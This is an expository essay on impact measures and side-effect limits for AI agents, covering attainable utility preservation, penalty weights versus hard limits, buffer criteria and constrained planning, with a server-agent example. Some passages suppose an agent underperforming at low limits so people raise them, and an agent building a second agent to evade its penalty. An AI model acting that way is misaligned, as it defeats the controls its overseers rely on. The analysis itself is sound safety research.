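The total penalty in units also depends on how finely the designer divides the work into actions. Splitting a change into small steps never lowers its total penalty, so the agent cannot get around the limit that way. But the total can include penalties for changes that the agent later reverses. Suppose the careful plan first moves the accounts files aside, lowering the chance of task 2 from 0.8 to 0.6, and later moves them back. The final loss is the same as before, but the plan's total penalty is 20 units higher.

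### The published version and its two scales

Turner and colleagues replaced the budget with a penalty weight, *w*, in the version they published in 2019. For each action, the agent receives

reward − *w* × (penalty ÷ scale),

where the penalty now covers only a finite set of auxiliary goals. If the designer uses the penalty of a mild action as the scale, as in the 2018 scheme, *w* plays the role of 1/*N*. The other scale, total attainable utility under doing nothing, expresses the penalty as a share of everything the agent could achieve.

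Rewriting the auxiliary rewards without changing the goals affects the two scales differently. For the goal of answering customer queries, moving files to slow storage lowered the best attainable score from 200 to 190. Suppose a mild action lowers it by 1, and the discount factor is 0.996.

| Rewards | Penalty | Penalty ÷ mild action | Penalty ÷ total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 10 ÷ 1 = 10 | 10 ÷ 200 = 0.05 |
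| Ten times larger | 100 | 100 ÷ 10 = 10 | 100 ÷ 2,000 = 0.05 |
| One extra point per step | 10 | 10 ÷ 1 = 10 | 10 ÷ 450 = 0.022 |

Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number doesn't change the scaled impact under either scale. Adding a constant to the rewards changes it when the scale is the total, but not when the scale is the mild action's penalty. One extra point per step adds 250 to the attainable utility whether or not the agent acts, so the mild action's penalty stays the same while the total grows. With the total as the scale, a limit of 0.03 would rule out moving the files under the original rewards but allow it after the constant is added, even though the constant doesn't change how anyone would pursue the goal. This is a good reason to prefer the mild action as the scale for a pass-fail limit.

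Subtracting 0.8 points per step would bring the total to zero and leave the ratio undefined. Turner and colleagues avoid this by requiring positive auxiliary rewards whenever the designer uses the total as the scale. *Low impact agency* (2023) uses absolute values in the scale, so negative scores can't cancel out positive ones, but the scale is still zero if the only goal has a score of zero.

The agent's own reward also needs a fixed scale. If it becomes ten times larger, *w* must increase by the same factor to produce the same behaviour. The 2018 scheme avoided this by keeping task utility between 0 and 1. The published version puts no cap on total reward, so the proof of a hard limit no longer applies. An action with a scaled penalty of 5 can still be worthwhile if it leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, because those rewards are together worth up to about 250.

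*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) addresses a mild form of this problem. In one experiment, the episode continued after the agent reached its goal, so the agent could collect more reward for the same penalty. To compensate, Turner multiplied the reward by 1 − γ, which keeps the discounted total at or below 1 when the reward is at most 1 per step.

### Five gridworlds

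Turner and colleagues tested the published version in five gridworlds, where the agent can move in four directions or do nothing for at most 20 steps. In four of them, it earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square and should avoid a side effect on the way: pushing a crate into a corner for good, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch or stopping a pallet moving towards someone. In the fifth, the agent earns its reward by taking a vase off a conveyor belt and should not put it back. Each side effect carries a penalty of 2 points, which the agent never sees. In the off-switch world, the episode ends early unless the agent disables the switch, so the agent does best by leaving the task unfinished.

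The agent had 30 auxiliary goals, each giving every state a random reward between 0 and 1. The default weight was 0.67, and the scale was total attainable utility. In the table, "yes" means a version achieved the best outcome. The full method plans nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the gridworld.

| Version | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
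| Without a model | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Baseline: starting state | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Baseline: never having acted | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Only losses count | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |

The version without a model disabled the off-switch because it looked only one step ahead. Suppose the only auxiliary goal pays 1 for every step the agent stays on. If the agent disables the switch at once, the attainable utility is 250. If it does nothing for one step, the attainable utility is still 249, because the agent could disable the switch at the next step, so the penalty is only 1. The full method assumes the agent keeps doing nothing, which leads to shutdown, so the penalty is much larger.

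Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to also pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and counted both gains and losses. The results are therefore evidence for those two design choices more than for attainable utility itself. They are no evidence for the paperclip unit, because every version of attainable utility preservation in the table used total attainable utility as its scale.

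Turner and colleagues also varied the weight, the discount factor and the number of auxiliary goals in the version without a model. In the crate world, small weights led to side effects. The number of goals the method needs is less clear. Turner repeats the 2019 figure of five in the relevant chapter of his thesis, but writes in its conclusion that the gridworlds needed more than a dozen.

At any weight above 1, the agent never reached the goal square, which follows from the formula. Reaching the goal ends the episode, and every attainable utility is then 0. The penalty for the last step therefore equals the sum of the attainable utilities under doing nothing. The scale is the same sum, so the ratio of penalty to scale is 1 and the agent receives 1 − *w* for finishing. That reward is 0.33 at the default weight and negative at any weight above 1, whichever random goals the designer draws.

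The same calculation shows why this ratio would make a poor pass-fail limit in these worlds. Finishing the task scores 1, the same as losing every option. A limit below 1 on single actions would prevent the agent from finishing, and a limit of exactly 1 would allow any loss. The designer would have to exempt the final step or measure what people can still do after the agent stops. Using a mild action as the scale doesn't solve the problem. If the mild action changes total attainable utility by 1%, finishing uses 100 units, and an agent with a budget of 100 or less has no reason to finish.

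Later versions of the penalty dropped the scale. Turner's thesis also covers SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which cells live or die according to simple rules. The penalty there was the average change in attainable utility, and its weight rose from 0.001 to 0.1 during training. In a task where new cells appeared at random, the agent caused 39% of a standard agent's side effects and earned 111% of its reward. In a simpler task, a final weight of 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving.

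Without a scale, a weight of 0.1 is meaningful only for the auxiliary goal in that experiment and can't be compared with the 0.67 from the gridworlds. Overman and Bayati also omit the scale, because their method adjusts the weight until the rate of bad outcomes meets a target. A fixed limit isn't adjusted this way, so it still needs a scale.

### When the unit is wrong

If compressing the folder had no measurable effect, the unit would be zero and every plan's scaled impact would be undefined. Turner's agent then deducts 1.01 for every action except doing nothing. It therefore stops working, and it can signal this so that its operators take it offline. A unit slightly above zero has almost the same effect. If the unit is 0.0001, the careful plan has an impact of 1,000 units, and an agent with a budget of 50 waits. Turner acknowledged that dividing by small numbers is usually a bad idea, but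 thought it acceptable here because he expected the unit to rise and fall with the other penalties. The two may move together when circumstances change, but an error in estimating the unit would change the unit without changing the other penalties.

Keeping the smallest unit ever calculated makes such an error permanent. Suppose the agent once estimates the effect of compressing the folder at 0.002 instead of 0.02. The careful plan's impact then measures 50 units instead of 5, and the plan's value at *N* = 50 falls from 0.6 to −0.3. The agent keeps waiting even after its estimates return to normal. Turner introduced the rule to keep the unit in line with current circumstances when the agent has strange beliefs, for example about shutdown, but the rule can only lower the unit.

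These errors make the agent too cautious, but a shrinking unit could also make it hurry. If the agent expects the unit to fall, it has a reason to delete files now, before the deletion counts as more units. Turner proved that the agent's evaluation of a plan stays consistent over time if the unit is constant. For a changing unit, he argued informally that the agent never expects its model to change in a particular direction. However, the lowest of a growing series of noisy estimates tends to fall even if the estimates show no trend.

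The agent might also try to enlarge the unit, for example by filling the disk until compressing a folder risks a crash. The deduction of 1.01 is meant to prevent this, but it applies to any expected increase, however small. If a typical action is as likely to raise the unit as to lower it, the rule forbids about half of all actions. Turner accepted this objection, which is most serious for agents with few actions to choose from. A larger estimate of the unit cannot replace a smaller one, which already removes most of the benefit of enlarging it, so a designer could probably ignore very small increases.

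Some reference actions are harmless only in certain situations. Suppose the disk is almost full when the agent starts work, and compressing a folder takes up space that the accounts database needs. If the loss from compressing is now 0.4, the quick plan counts as 2 units of impact instead of 40. Turner's minimum over 50 similar actions helps only if at least one of them avoids the problem, and 50 ways of compressing a folder may all need the same space. Reference actions that use different resources would be safer. The published version is more exposed to this problem because it recalculates the scale in every state and keeps no minimum.

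The impact of making a paperclip can also be too small a unit. People expect the device to make paperclips, but almost any other action slightly changes the chance that they will switch the agent off. Shutdown reduces every attainable utility to zero, so if these utilities are close to 1, a change of 0.1 percentage points in that chance changes each of them by about 0.001. With a unit of 0.00001, that is 100 units. The unit doesn't include this effect because the agent calculates the unit immediately after the action. Turner hoped that the effect would make the agent avoid actions people disapprove of, but he did not know whether it would be too restrictive.

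The most extreme test is an agent with complete control over every particle in the universe. Under a good measure, a large influence on the world should still count as a high impact. But this agent can reverse anything it does, so no action changes what it can achieve. The unit of impact is therefore zero, and the agent does nothing. Turner called this result trivial and considered a less extreme case, an agent with a solar system's worth of computing power. He expected this agent's budget to stay roughly the same, but thought it might make several times as many paperclips by using the budget more efficiently.

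Like attainable utility itself, the unit can leave out losses that affect only other people. Turner proves that if an agent can get from one state to another and back in at most *k* steps each way, attainable utility differs between the two states by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ), for any goal with rewards between 0 and 1. With ten steps and a discount factor of 0.996, this is about 9.8 out of a possible 250. Deleting a customer record that the agent can rebuild in ten steps would therefore incur only a small penalty, even if the staff could not rebuild it. The server table avoids this problem because its probabilities, including those used to set the unit of 0.02, describe what the staff can do.

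## Raising a limit step by step without reaching a harmful plan

A reference action gives a limit its unit, but the designer still has to choose the number of units. The obvious method is to start with a limit so strict that the agent does nothing, loosen it a little at a time, and stop as soon as the agent does something useful. Suppose the unit is the impact of compressing one small folder. The server agent does nothing at limits of 1, 2, 3 and 4. At 5 it follows the careful plan, and the company stops there. The company didn't need to know in advance that the careful plan has an impact of 5 units, or that the quick plan, which deletes every backup, has an impact of 40.

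In 2018, Turner recommended choosing *N*, the size of his impact budget, by raising it step by step. He warned that people wouldn't know which new plans a larger budget allowed until they tried it, so they should stop at the first useful system.

### Objections to the procedure

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, had already described the same procedure for a penalty and doubted that it was safe. The designer begins with a penalty weight so large that the AI does nothing, then reduces it until the AI makes some progress on its task. But the designer doesn't know the right weight, or how fast to approach it. The AI might do nothing for a million steps, and the next step might skip the safe range and land in the dangerous one. On the server, a company that starts with a limit of 4 and multiplies it by ten goes straight from an agent that waits to one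 that deletes the backups. Overshooting is most dangerous when people can't reliably judge each plan before the agent carries it out, because otherwise they could reject the harmful ones.

Smaller steps help only if there is a safe range, and Armstrong and Levinstein thought there might not be one. They measured impact against a world in which the AI was never switched on. If people notice that the AI has done anything at all, they may report and discuss it, and the news could affect economic policy or the future development of AI. Even a modest action would then have a large impact, so the AI would have to either do nothing or change a great deal.

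Lindner and colleagues describe a similar problem in environments that react strongly to whatever the agent does. At most penalty weights the agent does nothing, and a weight low enough to make it act may also allow harmful side effects. This happens because the measure cannot distinguish harmful side effects from chaotic changes, such as the slight effect an agent's movement has on the weather. They reject the remedy of making the agent worse at prediction so that it doesn't foresee chaotic changes, because an agent has to predict consequences to avoid side effects.

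Another objection, which Turner credits to a colleague, Abram, is that the scheme invites abuse by greedy humans. In the server example, staff who want the 0.3 of task score that the careful plan leaves unclaimed could raise the limit one unit at a time from 5 to 39 and see no change, but at 40 the system would delete the backups. Turner accepted the objection but saw no robust, automatic way to find the lowest workable and safe level without relying on human values. He also preferred a number that people raise gradually to a scheme without one, in which nobody would know beforehand how much impact to expect. That is a reason to use the procedure, but it doesn't reduce the temptation to keep raising the limit. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) makes a related point about competition. Where a side-effect penalty lowers performance, developers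 may have an incentive to cut corners on safety.

The procedure also assumes that the agent does its best at every setting. An agent that held back at low limits could lead people to raise them. Turner didn't expect this from an agent built to his formula, because helping a later agent to have a larger impact would incur a penalty. This reasoning applies only to agents that actually choose their plans by the formula.

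### Which plan is best at each setting

Turner later analysed the procedure more exactly, writing under his online name. TurnTrout (2020), in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, asked which plan is best at each value of a number *R*. Under a limit, *R* is the highest impact allowed. Under a penalty, the agent maximises

task score − impact ÷ *R*.

In the second case *R* is 1 divided by the penalty weight, so raising *R* lets the agent choose plans with more impact under both rules. If *R* is small enough, the agent chooses a plan with the lowest possible impact, which usually means doing nothing. If *R* is large enough, it chooses the plan with the highest score, whatever the impact.

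Under a limit, a plan becomes available when *R* equals its impact, and the agent chooses it unless another available plan scores higher. Under a penalty, a plan with a higher score and a higher impact overtakes another plan when

*R* > (difference in impact) ÷ (difference in task score).

The agent therefore switches from waiting to the careful plan at 5 ÷ 0.7, or about 7.1. The quick plan would beat waiting at 40 ÷ 1.0 = 40, but by then the agent has already switched to the careful plan. The quick plan scores only 0.3 more than the careful plan for 35 more units, so the agent switches to it at 35 ÷ 0.3, or about 116.7.

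| Plan | Task score | Impact in units | Best from, under a limit | Best from, under a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful plan | 0.7 | 5 | 5 | 7.1 |
| Quick plan | 1.0 | 40 | 40 | 116.7 |
| Third plan | 0.9 | 40 | never | never |

The third plan is never best because the quick plan has the same impact and a higher score.

TurnTrout illustrates the penalty rule with paid work. Mowing a lawn earns $20 for one hour, and a newspaper round earns $45 for four. On its own, the newspaper round is worth doing for anyone who values an hour at less than $11.25. But someone who could mow the lawn instead would earn only $25 more for three extra hours, so they should choose the newspaper round only if they value an hour at less than about $8.33.

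### What a hard limit gives up

The quick plan appears at a value of *R* 8 times higher than the careful plan does under a limit, and about 16 times higher under a penalty. Someone who raises *R* without knowing where either plan lies can therefore multiply it by a factor about twice as large at each step under a penalty. This is a disadvantage of hard limits. TurnTrout concentrates on penalties partly because they tend to put catastrophes further away.

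The size of that cost depends on the task scores. Suppose the quick plan has *r* times the impact of the careful plan, and the careful plan earns a share *s* of the quick plan's score. The factor between their appearances is *r* under a limit and

(*r* − 1) × *s* ÷ (1 − *s*)

under a penalty. With *r* = 8 and *s* = 0.7, the second expression gives 16.3. If the careful plan scored only 0.5, the factor under a penalty would be 7, slightly worse than under a limit. At a score of 0.3 it would be 3.

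If the careful plan scored below 0.125, it would never be the best option under a penalty. With a score of 0.1, for example, it would not overtake waiting until *R* reached 50, but the quick plan overtakes waiting at 40. Gradually loosening the penalty would then take the agent straight from waiting to deleting the backups, however small the steps. A limit set anywhere from 5 to just under 40 would still select the careful plan.

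This follows from a general result. TurnTrout proves that every plan that is best under a penalty at some value of *R* is also best under a limit at some value, and notes that the reverse is false. *Low impact agency* compares the trade-off between task value and impact to the one between return and risk, and suggests that an agent should keep to the "efficient frontier", the set of plans for which no alternative offers more value without more impact. A limit can select any plan on this frontier, while a penalty can miss some of them, as in Ramirez and colleagues' cos *x* example.

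An exaggerated score, such as the earlier 3.0 for the quick plan, also shrinks the gap under a penalty. The quick plan then overtakes the careful plan at about 15.2 instead of 116.7, only 2.1 times the value at which the careful plan appears. Under a limit, the quick plan still appears at 40. Donald Hobson raised an extreme version of this problem in a comment on the 2020 post. He imagined a plan with an impact of 10⁵⁰ and a utility of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which he would not want any agent to carry out, and concluded that a constraint was better. TurnTrout replied that utility in his analysis lies between 0 and 1, the same cap that turned the 2018 penalty into a hard limit. He added that there were good theoretical reasons not to use constraints, but did not give them in his reply.

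### The buffer criterion

The server has four known plans, but a real agent may have billions, and nobody can work out where each becomes best. TurnTrout first derived bounds for individual plans but found them useless in practice. If scores are stored as 32-bit numbers, the next-best plan may score only 0.0000001 less, and the upper bound on when a plan appears is then ten million times its impact. He therefore asked instead when some satisfactory plan must have appeared.

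The answer depends on four estimates. *I*<sub>cat</sub> is a lower bound on the impact of any catastrophic plan. *I*<sub>sat</sub> is an upper bound on the impact of the reasonable plans, excluding any plan for which another plan scores higher with equal or less impact. *u*<sub>high</sub> and *u*<sub>low</sub> are the scores of the best and worst reasonable plans. All scores lie between 0 and 1.

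Under a penalty, the best reasonable plan has overtaken every plan that scores less than *u*<sub>low</sub> by the time *R* reaches

*R*<sub>sat</sub> = *I*<sub>sat</sub> ÷ (*u*<sub>high</sub> − *u*<sub>low</sub>).

A catastrophic plan can gain at most 1 in score over doing nothing, so it can't be best until *R* reaches *I*<sub>cat</sub>. The buffer is α if this second value is at least 1 + α times the first, which is true when

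(*I*<sub>cat</sub> ÷ *I*<sub>sat</sub>) × (*u*<sub>high</sub> − *u*<sub>low</sub>) ≥ 1 + α.

The designer divides the smallest catastrophic impact by the largest reasonable impact, then multiplies the result by the gap in score between the best and worst reasonable plans. In TurnTrout's example, catastrophes have at least 10 times the impact of reasonable plans and the gap is 0.3, so the product is 3 and the buffer is 2. A catastrophic plan cannot be best until *R* is at least three times the value at which a reasonable plan is guaranteed.

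A sharper version uses the fact that the agent will already have a reasonable plan by the time a catastrophe could appear. The catastrophe must then beat that plan instead of beating inaction. The condition becomes

((*I*<sub>cat</sub> − *I*<sub>sat</sub>) ÷ *I*<sub>sat</sub>) × ((*u*<sub>high</sub> − *u*<sub>low</sub>) ÷ (1 − *u*<sub>low</sub>)) ≥ 1 + α.

If the worst reasonable plan scores 0.4, the left side is 9 × 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 4.5. TurnTrout calls this "4.5-buffering", but by his definition the buffer is 3.5.

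A designer who knows the buffer can avoid jumping over the safe range, which was Armstrong and Levinstein's worry, by never multiplying *R* by more than 1 + α. The step after the last useless setting then cannot reach a catastrophe. With a buffer of 2, the designer can safely double *R* each time, and 20 doublings raise *R* about a millionfold. The designer can also skip the search and start at *R*<sub>sat</sub>.

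In the server example, suppose the company would accept any score from 0.4 to 0.7 and counts the quick plan as the catastrophe. The impact ratio is 8 and the gap is 0.3, so the simple criterion gives 2.4 and the sharper one gives 3.5. Both are safe because they are below the true factor of 16.3. *R*<sub>sat</sub> is 5 ÷ 0.3, or about 16.7, so a company that started at 17 would get the careful plan on the first attempt.

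For a hard limit, the guarantee is simpler because 1 + α is just the ratio of the impacts, as TurnTrout acknowledged in the comments. If catastrophes have 10 times the impact of reasonable plans, the designer can count on a factor of 10 under a limit, but only 3 or 4.5 under a penalty. The guaranteed factor is always smaller under a penalty, because both versions of the criterion multiply the ratio, or the ratio minus 1, by a fraction no greater than 1. A penalty may leave more room, as it does on the server, but a designer who knows only bounds on the plans' impacts can't rely on that, and so loses nothing by choosing a hard limit.

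### How small a catastrophe can look

The guarantee depends above all on the lower bound on the impact of catastrophes. The bound has to hold for every catastrophic plan, including those nobody has thought of.

Suppose the server agent finds a plan that deletes tax records the company is legally required to keep. None of the four later tasks uses those records, so the plan's measured impact is 4 units, and it scores 0.9. The agent chooses this plan once the limit reaches 4. It never chooses the careful plan at any limit, because the careful plan has a lower score and a higher measured impact. The company sees its first useful result at 4 and stops raising the limit, as the procedure recommends. Starting with a low limit doesn't protect against harm that the measure misses. It may make such harm more likely, because the procedure stops at the useful plan with the lowest measured impact.

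Stuart Armstrong described a more elaborate exception for a version of attainable utility preservation that penalises an agent for becoming better able to achieve its own goal. The agent builds a second agent that pursues the same goal and restricts the first. The first agent's abilities barely change, so its penalty stays close to zero while the second agent acts freely. The penalty for building the second agent may also be very small, because pausing for one step only delays the second agent's completion by one step. Turner largely agreed that an agent able to restrict its own future actions could undermine the measure, and he left the problem open.

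TurnTrout concedes that the case for any particular ratio will be informal, but calls it "informal reasoning about the right thing". This is a fair defence, because one counterexample would disprove the claim that every catastrophe has at least ten times the impact of a reasonable plan, whereas it is hard to say what would disprove the claim that a penalty is probably severe enough. But failing to find a counterexample is weak evidence for the ratio when the agent may be better than its critics at finding unusual plans.

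The upper bound on reasonable plans can fail too. Armstrong and Levinstein's second objection is, in effect, that *I*<sub>sat</sub> may be very large. Suppose that news of the agent's activity adds 100 units to every server plan except waiting. The careful plan now has an impact of 105 and the quick plan 140, so the ratio falls from 8 to 1.33. A limit of 105 to 139 still selects the careful plan. No penalty setting selects it, because the quick plan overtakes waiting at a setting of 140, before the careful plan would at 150.

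The minimum score the company accepts for a reasonable plan also matters. If it rejected any plan scoring below 0.69, the gap would shrink from 0.3 to 0.01, and the simple criterion would guarantee a buffer only if catastrophes had more than 100 times the impact of reasonable plans. At least one reasonable plan must also achieve the upper score, because that plan overtakes the useless ones.

The buffer also doesn't protect against plans that are bad but not catastrophic. A plan that deletes half the backups might have an impact of 20 units, which is too much for the company to accept but below the level it calls catastrophic. The buffer doesn't cover plans that become available later, either. If the company replaces the model with a more capable one, the new agent may find a plan that the old one could not, so the company has to check its four estimates again.

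### Where to start

Because a buffer is a ratio, it doesn't provide a safe starting value for *R*. TurnTrout illustrates this with an exercise in which a team has proved that its agent has a buffer of 1, and plans to start at *R* = 1 and raise it modestly. This approach is flawed because nothing shows that *R* = 1 is safe.

On the server, *R* = 1 is safe if it means one folder's worth of impact. If the company instead measures impact as the average drop in probability, the careful plan has an impact of 0.025 and the quick plan 0.2. A limit of 1 then allows every plan, and the agent deletes the backups on its first run. A penalty with *R* = 1 has the same result, because the quick plan becomes best at about 0.58. The factors of 8 and 16 are the same as before, but *R* = 1 is already above the values at which the agent adopts each plan.

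TurnTrout's solution is to start at the impact of making one paperclip and raise *R* by the same amount each time. Each step is proportionally smaller than the last. Going from 1 to 2 doubles *R*, which is the most that a buffer of 1 allows, while going from 39 to 40 raises it by less than 3%. The method's safety still depends on the unit, since if the reference action has an unexpectedly large impact, even the first setting could be high enough to allow a catastrophe.

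### Penalty weights in SafeLife

In the SafeLife experiments of 2019 and 2020, trained agents were sensitive to the penalty weight. The experiments used small neural networks trained from scratch on one game, so they are a weak guide to current AI agents. In the game's main tasks, the agent earns points by creating or removing patterns of living cells. Separate green patterns have no effect on its score, but disturbing them counts as a side effect.

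*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced the game and tested a simple penalty that subtracted a fixed amount from the agent's reward for every cell that differed from its starting state. Each agent ran ten times on each of 100 levels. A penalty of 1 per cell balanced performance and safety reasonably well, both for creating patterns and for removing them, although the agents still caused considerable damage. With larger penalties, the agents tended towards inaction and never completed their goals. No single penalty size was clearly best, because the penalty almost always reduced performance.

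In some levels, raising the weight made the agent less useful without making it safer. When the agent only had to reach an exit, even fairly mild penalties almost completely stopped it from getting there and did not improve its safety score. In levels where new cells appeared at random, the starting-state baseline gave the agent a reason to destroy them, as it did with the customer's sushi, and no weight can correct that.

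Turner and colleagues used attainable utility on a single auxiliary goal instead. In an easy pattern-creation task, they tried final weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5. At 0.1, their default, the agent earned 98% of the reward of an agent without the penalty and caused just over half the side effects. The agent stopped moving at weights above 0.5, which is only five times the default. A buffer depends on the distance between the weight that makes the agent useless and the weight too low to prevent harm. The results show roughly where the first is but not the second, because Turner and colleagues tried no final weights between 0 and 0.1.

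They tuned the method on this task and then used the same settings on three others. When the task was to remove patterns, the penalty prevented only a quarter of the side effects. In levels with more green patterns, the agent with the penalty caused 63% of the side effects that an agent without it did, and earned less reward. Even within a task, the results seemed to depend on which randomly generated levels the agent trained on. A weight that works well in one set of tests may therefore be too loose or too strict in another.

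Both teams increased the penalty during training, which is the reverse of the cautious procedure. Turner and colleagues explain that if side effects are penalized too heavily, the agent has no time to adapt its behaviour and avoids the penalty by doing nothing. A low initial weight lets it learn the task first. They also warn that the agent can still make serious mistakes during training. In a game those mistakes harm nobody, but on a company's server the agent could delete the backups before the penalty was strong enough to stop it. To follow the cautious procedure with these agents, a designer could train a separate agent in simulation for each weight, then deploy them one at a time, starting with the one trained with the highest weight.

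Overman and Bayati consider their newer method less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes because it adjusts the weight based on observed failures, and waiting for a failure could be disastrous.

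## Keeping the intended task possible

A designer can find a workable limit by trial and error, raising it step by step. A designer with a good model of the task can instead calculate which limits are worth considering. The lowest is the smallest side effect that any plan for completing the task can have, since a lower limit would make the task impossible. The highest is the side effect the system would have if it ignored the limit and did the task as well as it could, since a higher limit would not change its behavior.

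On the server, the useful interval runs from 5 units, the impact of the careful plan, to 40, the impact of the quick plan.

The lower end of the interval depends on what counts as doing the task. If the company needs a task score of at least 0.8, the careful plan's 0.7 is too low. Only the quick plan and the third plan remain, both with an impact of 40. The interval then disappears, because any limit that allows the task also allows the agent to delete every backup.

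### Calculating the two ends

A constrained Markov decision process assigns each action a reward and a cost. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost is at most *R*. For side effects, the cost of an action is the option loss it causes.

Finding the upper end is an ordinary planning problem. The designer ignores side effects, finds the policy with the highest reward, and calculates its expected side effects. If several policies tie, the one with the smallest expected side effects sets the upper end. For the lower end, the designer ignores the reward and finds the smallest expected side effects among policies that do the task. Without that restriction, the lower end would often be zero, because a policy that does nothing would qualify.

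Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, calculated both ends of the range of useful limits on average overshoot for a simulated drone that had to reach a height of one metre. Before each flight, a program used the drone's starting state and payload to choose one of six controllers. Fast controllers followed the target more closely than slow ones but rose further above it. Always choosing the controller with the smallest expected overshoot gave an average of about 0.44 cm, and ignoring overshoot gave about 2.0 cm.

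A limit that has to hold for every starting state must be at least the smallest overshoot achievable from the most difficult starting state, which is usually more than the average of 0.44 cm. A limit that is feasible on average can therefore be impossible to meet on some flights.

### The price of tightening

The interval shows which limits have an effect, but not how much each one reduces performance. In a constrained Markov decision process, the Lagrange multiplier gives the rate at which the task score falls as the designer tightens the limit.

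The usual theory limits expected impact, so the agent may choose between plans at random. With a limit of 12 units, the server agent does best by following the quick plan one time in five and the careful plan otherwise. Its expected impact is 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 5 = 12, and its expected score is 0.76. Tightening the limit by one unit makes the quick plan slightly less likely and lowers the expected score by 0.3 ÷ 35, or about 0.0086. Below 5 units, the agent has to mix the careful plan with waiting, and each unit of tightening lowers the expected score by 0.7 ÷ 5 = 0.14. Above 40 units, tightening the limit does not change the score.

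These prices equal the penalty weights at which the agent switches plans, 1 ÷ 116.7 and 1 ÷ 7.1.

A company that doesn't want its agent to delete the backups in one run out of five has to apply the limit to each plan. Tightening the limit then has a very different effect. Going from 39 units to 5 loses nothing, because the careful plan is the best choice throughout that range, but the next step down loses the whole 0.7.

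Pandit and colleagues also calculated the price for their drone and for a simulated building. In the building, a program chose one of eight thermostat schedules each day to save energy. The side effect was discomfort, measured in kelvin-hours, which combine how far the temperature was outside the comfortable range with how long it stayed there.

| Case | Useful interval | Limit | Lowest tracking error or energy use | Multiplier |
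|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 0.44 to 2.0 cm | 2 cm | 0.116 | 0.11 |
| Drone | 0.44 to 2.0 cm | 1.75 cm | 0.125 | 1.16 |
| Drone | 0.44 to 2.0 cm | 0.5 cm | 0.292 | 6.04 |
| Building | 0.01 to 34.9 K·h/day | 30 K·h/day | 0.055 | 0.10 |
| Building | 0.01 to 34.9 K·h/day | 10 K·h/day | 0.099 | 0.31 |
| Building | 0.01 to 34.9 K·h/day | 2 K·h/day | 0.127 | 0.34 |

The multipliers apply to side effects measured on a scale from 0 to 1, not in centimetres or kelvin-hours. For the drone, the multiplier rises about 55-fold as the limit tightens from 2 cm to 0.5 cm. Much of that increase comes at the start, because a limit of 2 cm hardly restricts the drone. From 1.75 cm to 0.5 cm, the multiplier rises about fivefold. For the building, the multiplier is almost the same at 2 kelvin-hours as at 10, so someone who accepts the trade-off at 10 has little reason not to tighten the limit to 2.

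The multiplier also shows how large the penalty weight must be to enforce the limit. When Pandit and colleagues capped the weight at 0.1, below the multiplier in both cases, discomfort in the building stayed near 29 kelvin-hours a day, almost three times the limit of 10. With a cap of 5 or more, discomfort settled close to the limit.

A designer who doesn't know the multiplier can still calculate an upper bound on it. Let δ be the gap between the limit and the lowest achievable cost, and suppose task scores run from 0 to 1. The agent can reduce its expected cost by a small amount ε by switching to the lowest-cost policy with probability ε ÷ δ. This lowers its expected score by at most ε ÷ δ, so the multiplier is at most 1 ÷ δ. The bound can be very loose near the lower end of the interval. For the drone at 0.5 cm, the bound is about 350, while the actual multiplier is 6.04.

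### One limit for six tasks

Because the interval differs from task to task, a limit that works for one task can severely hinder another. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, tested this on six simulated robot tasks. In three of them, a robot had to reach a target, push a box or press the right button, and each collision added 1 to the total cost. In the other three, a robot had to run forwards, and each step above a speed limit added 1. The usual limits on total cost for these tasks range from 5 to 40. Li and colleagues also trained agents with a limit of 20 on every task. The table gives the results for agents trained on the true costs.

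| Task | Usual limit | Return at usual limit | Return at limit of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 20 | 23.50 | 23.50 |
| Push a box | 35 | 4.77 | 1.81 |
| Press a button | 40 | 8.96 | 2.62 |
| HalfCheetah (running) | 5 | 2,619 | 2,803 |
| Walker2d (running) | 5 | 3,057 | 3,075 |
| Humanoid (running) | 5 | 5,876 | 6,248 |

Returns fell by 62% for pushing and 71% for pressing buttons. Li and colleagues describe the returns as "near zero", which overstates the fall for these agents. The agents kept within the limit, with average costs of 19.82 and 18.50, but lost much of their return by doing so. Some of this loss may come from the training method, since a better-trained agent might collide less often for the same return. On the running tasks, a limit four times looser raised returns by at most 7%.

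Li and colleagues follow the common practice of giving harder tasks looser limits, so that tests of different algorithms are informative. This makes sense for a benchmark, but it is a poor way to decide how much harm to accept. The button-pressing robot is allowed to collide twice as often as the one that only has to reach a target, only because its task is harder. A company that set limits this way would let an agent delete more backups whenever a job was difficult to do without deleting them. A limit inside the useful interval is workable, but the loss it allows may still be unacceptable.

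### Checking that a budget can still be kept

A limit that is feasible when the agent starts can become impossible to meet halfway through. Suppose the server agent has a budget of 8 units and is considering moving the accounts database. Shutting the database down uses 3 units, and restarting it uses at least 6 more. A check that only adds up the units used so far would allow the shutdown. The agent would then have no way to restart the database within its budget.

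*Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) avoids this with budget-conditioned safety sets. The method calculates the lowest expected cost from each state onward, and a state belongs to the safety set for a given budget if that cost is no greater than the budget. An action passes if its own cost plus the lowest expected cost afterwards is within the budget. The smallest such sum among a state's actions is the state's own lowest expected cost, so every state in the set has at least one action that passes. If leaving the database off isn't an option, the shutdown needs 9 units, so it fails with a budget of 8 and passes with a budget of 10.

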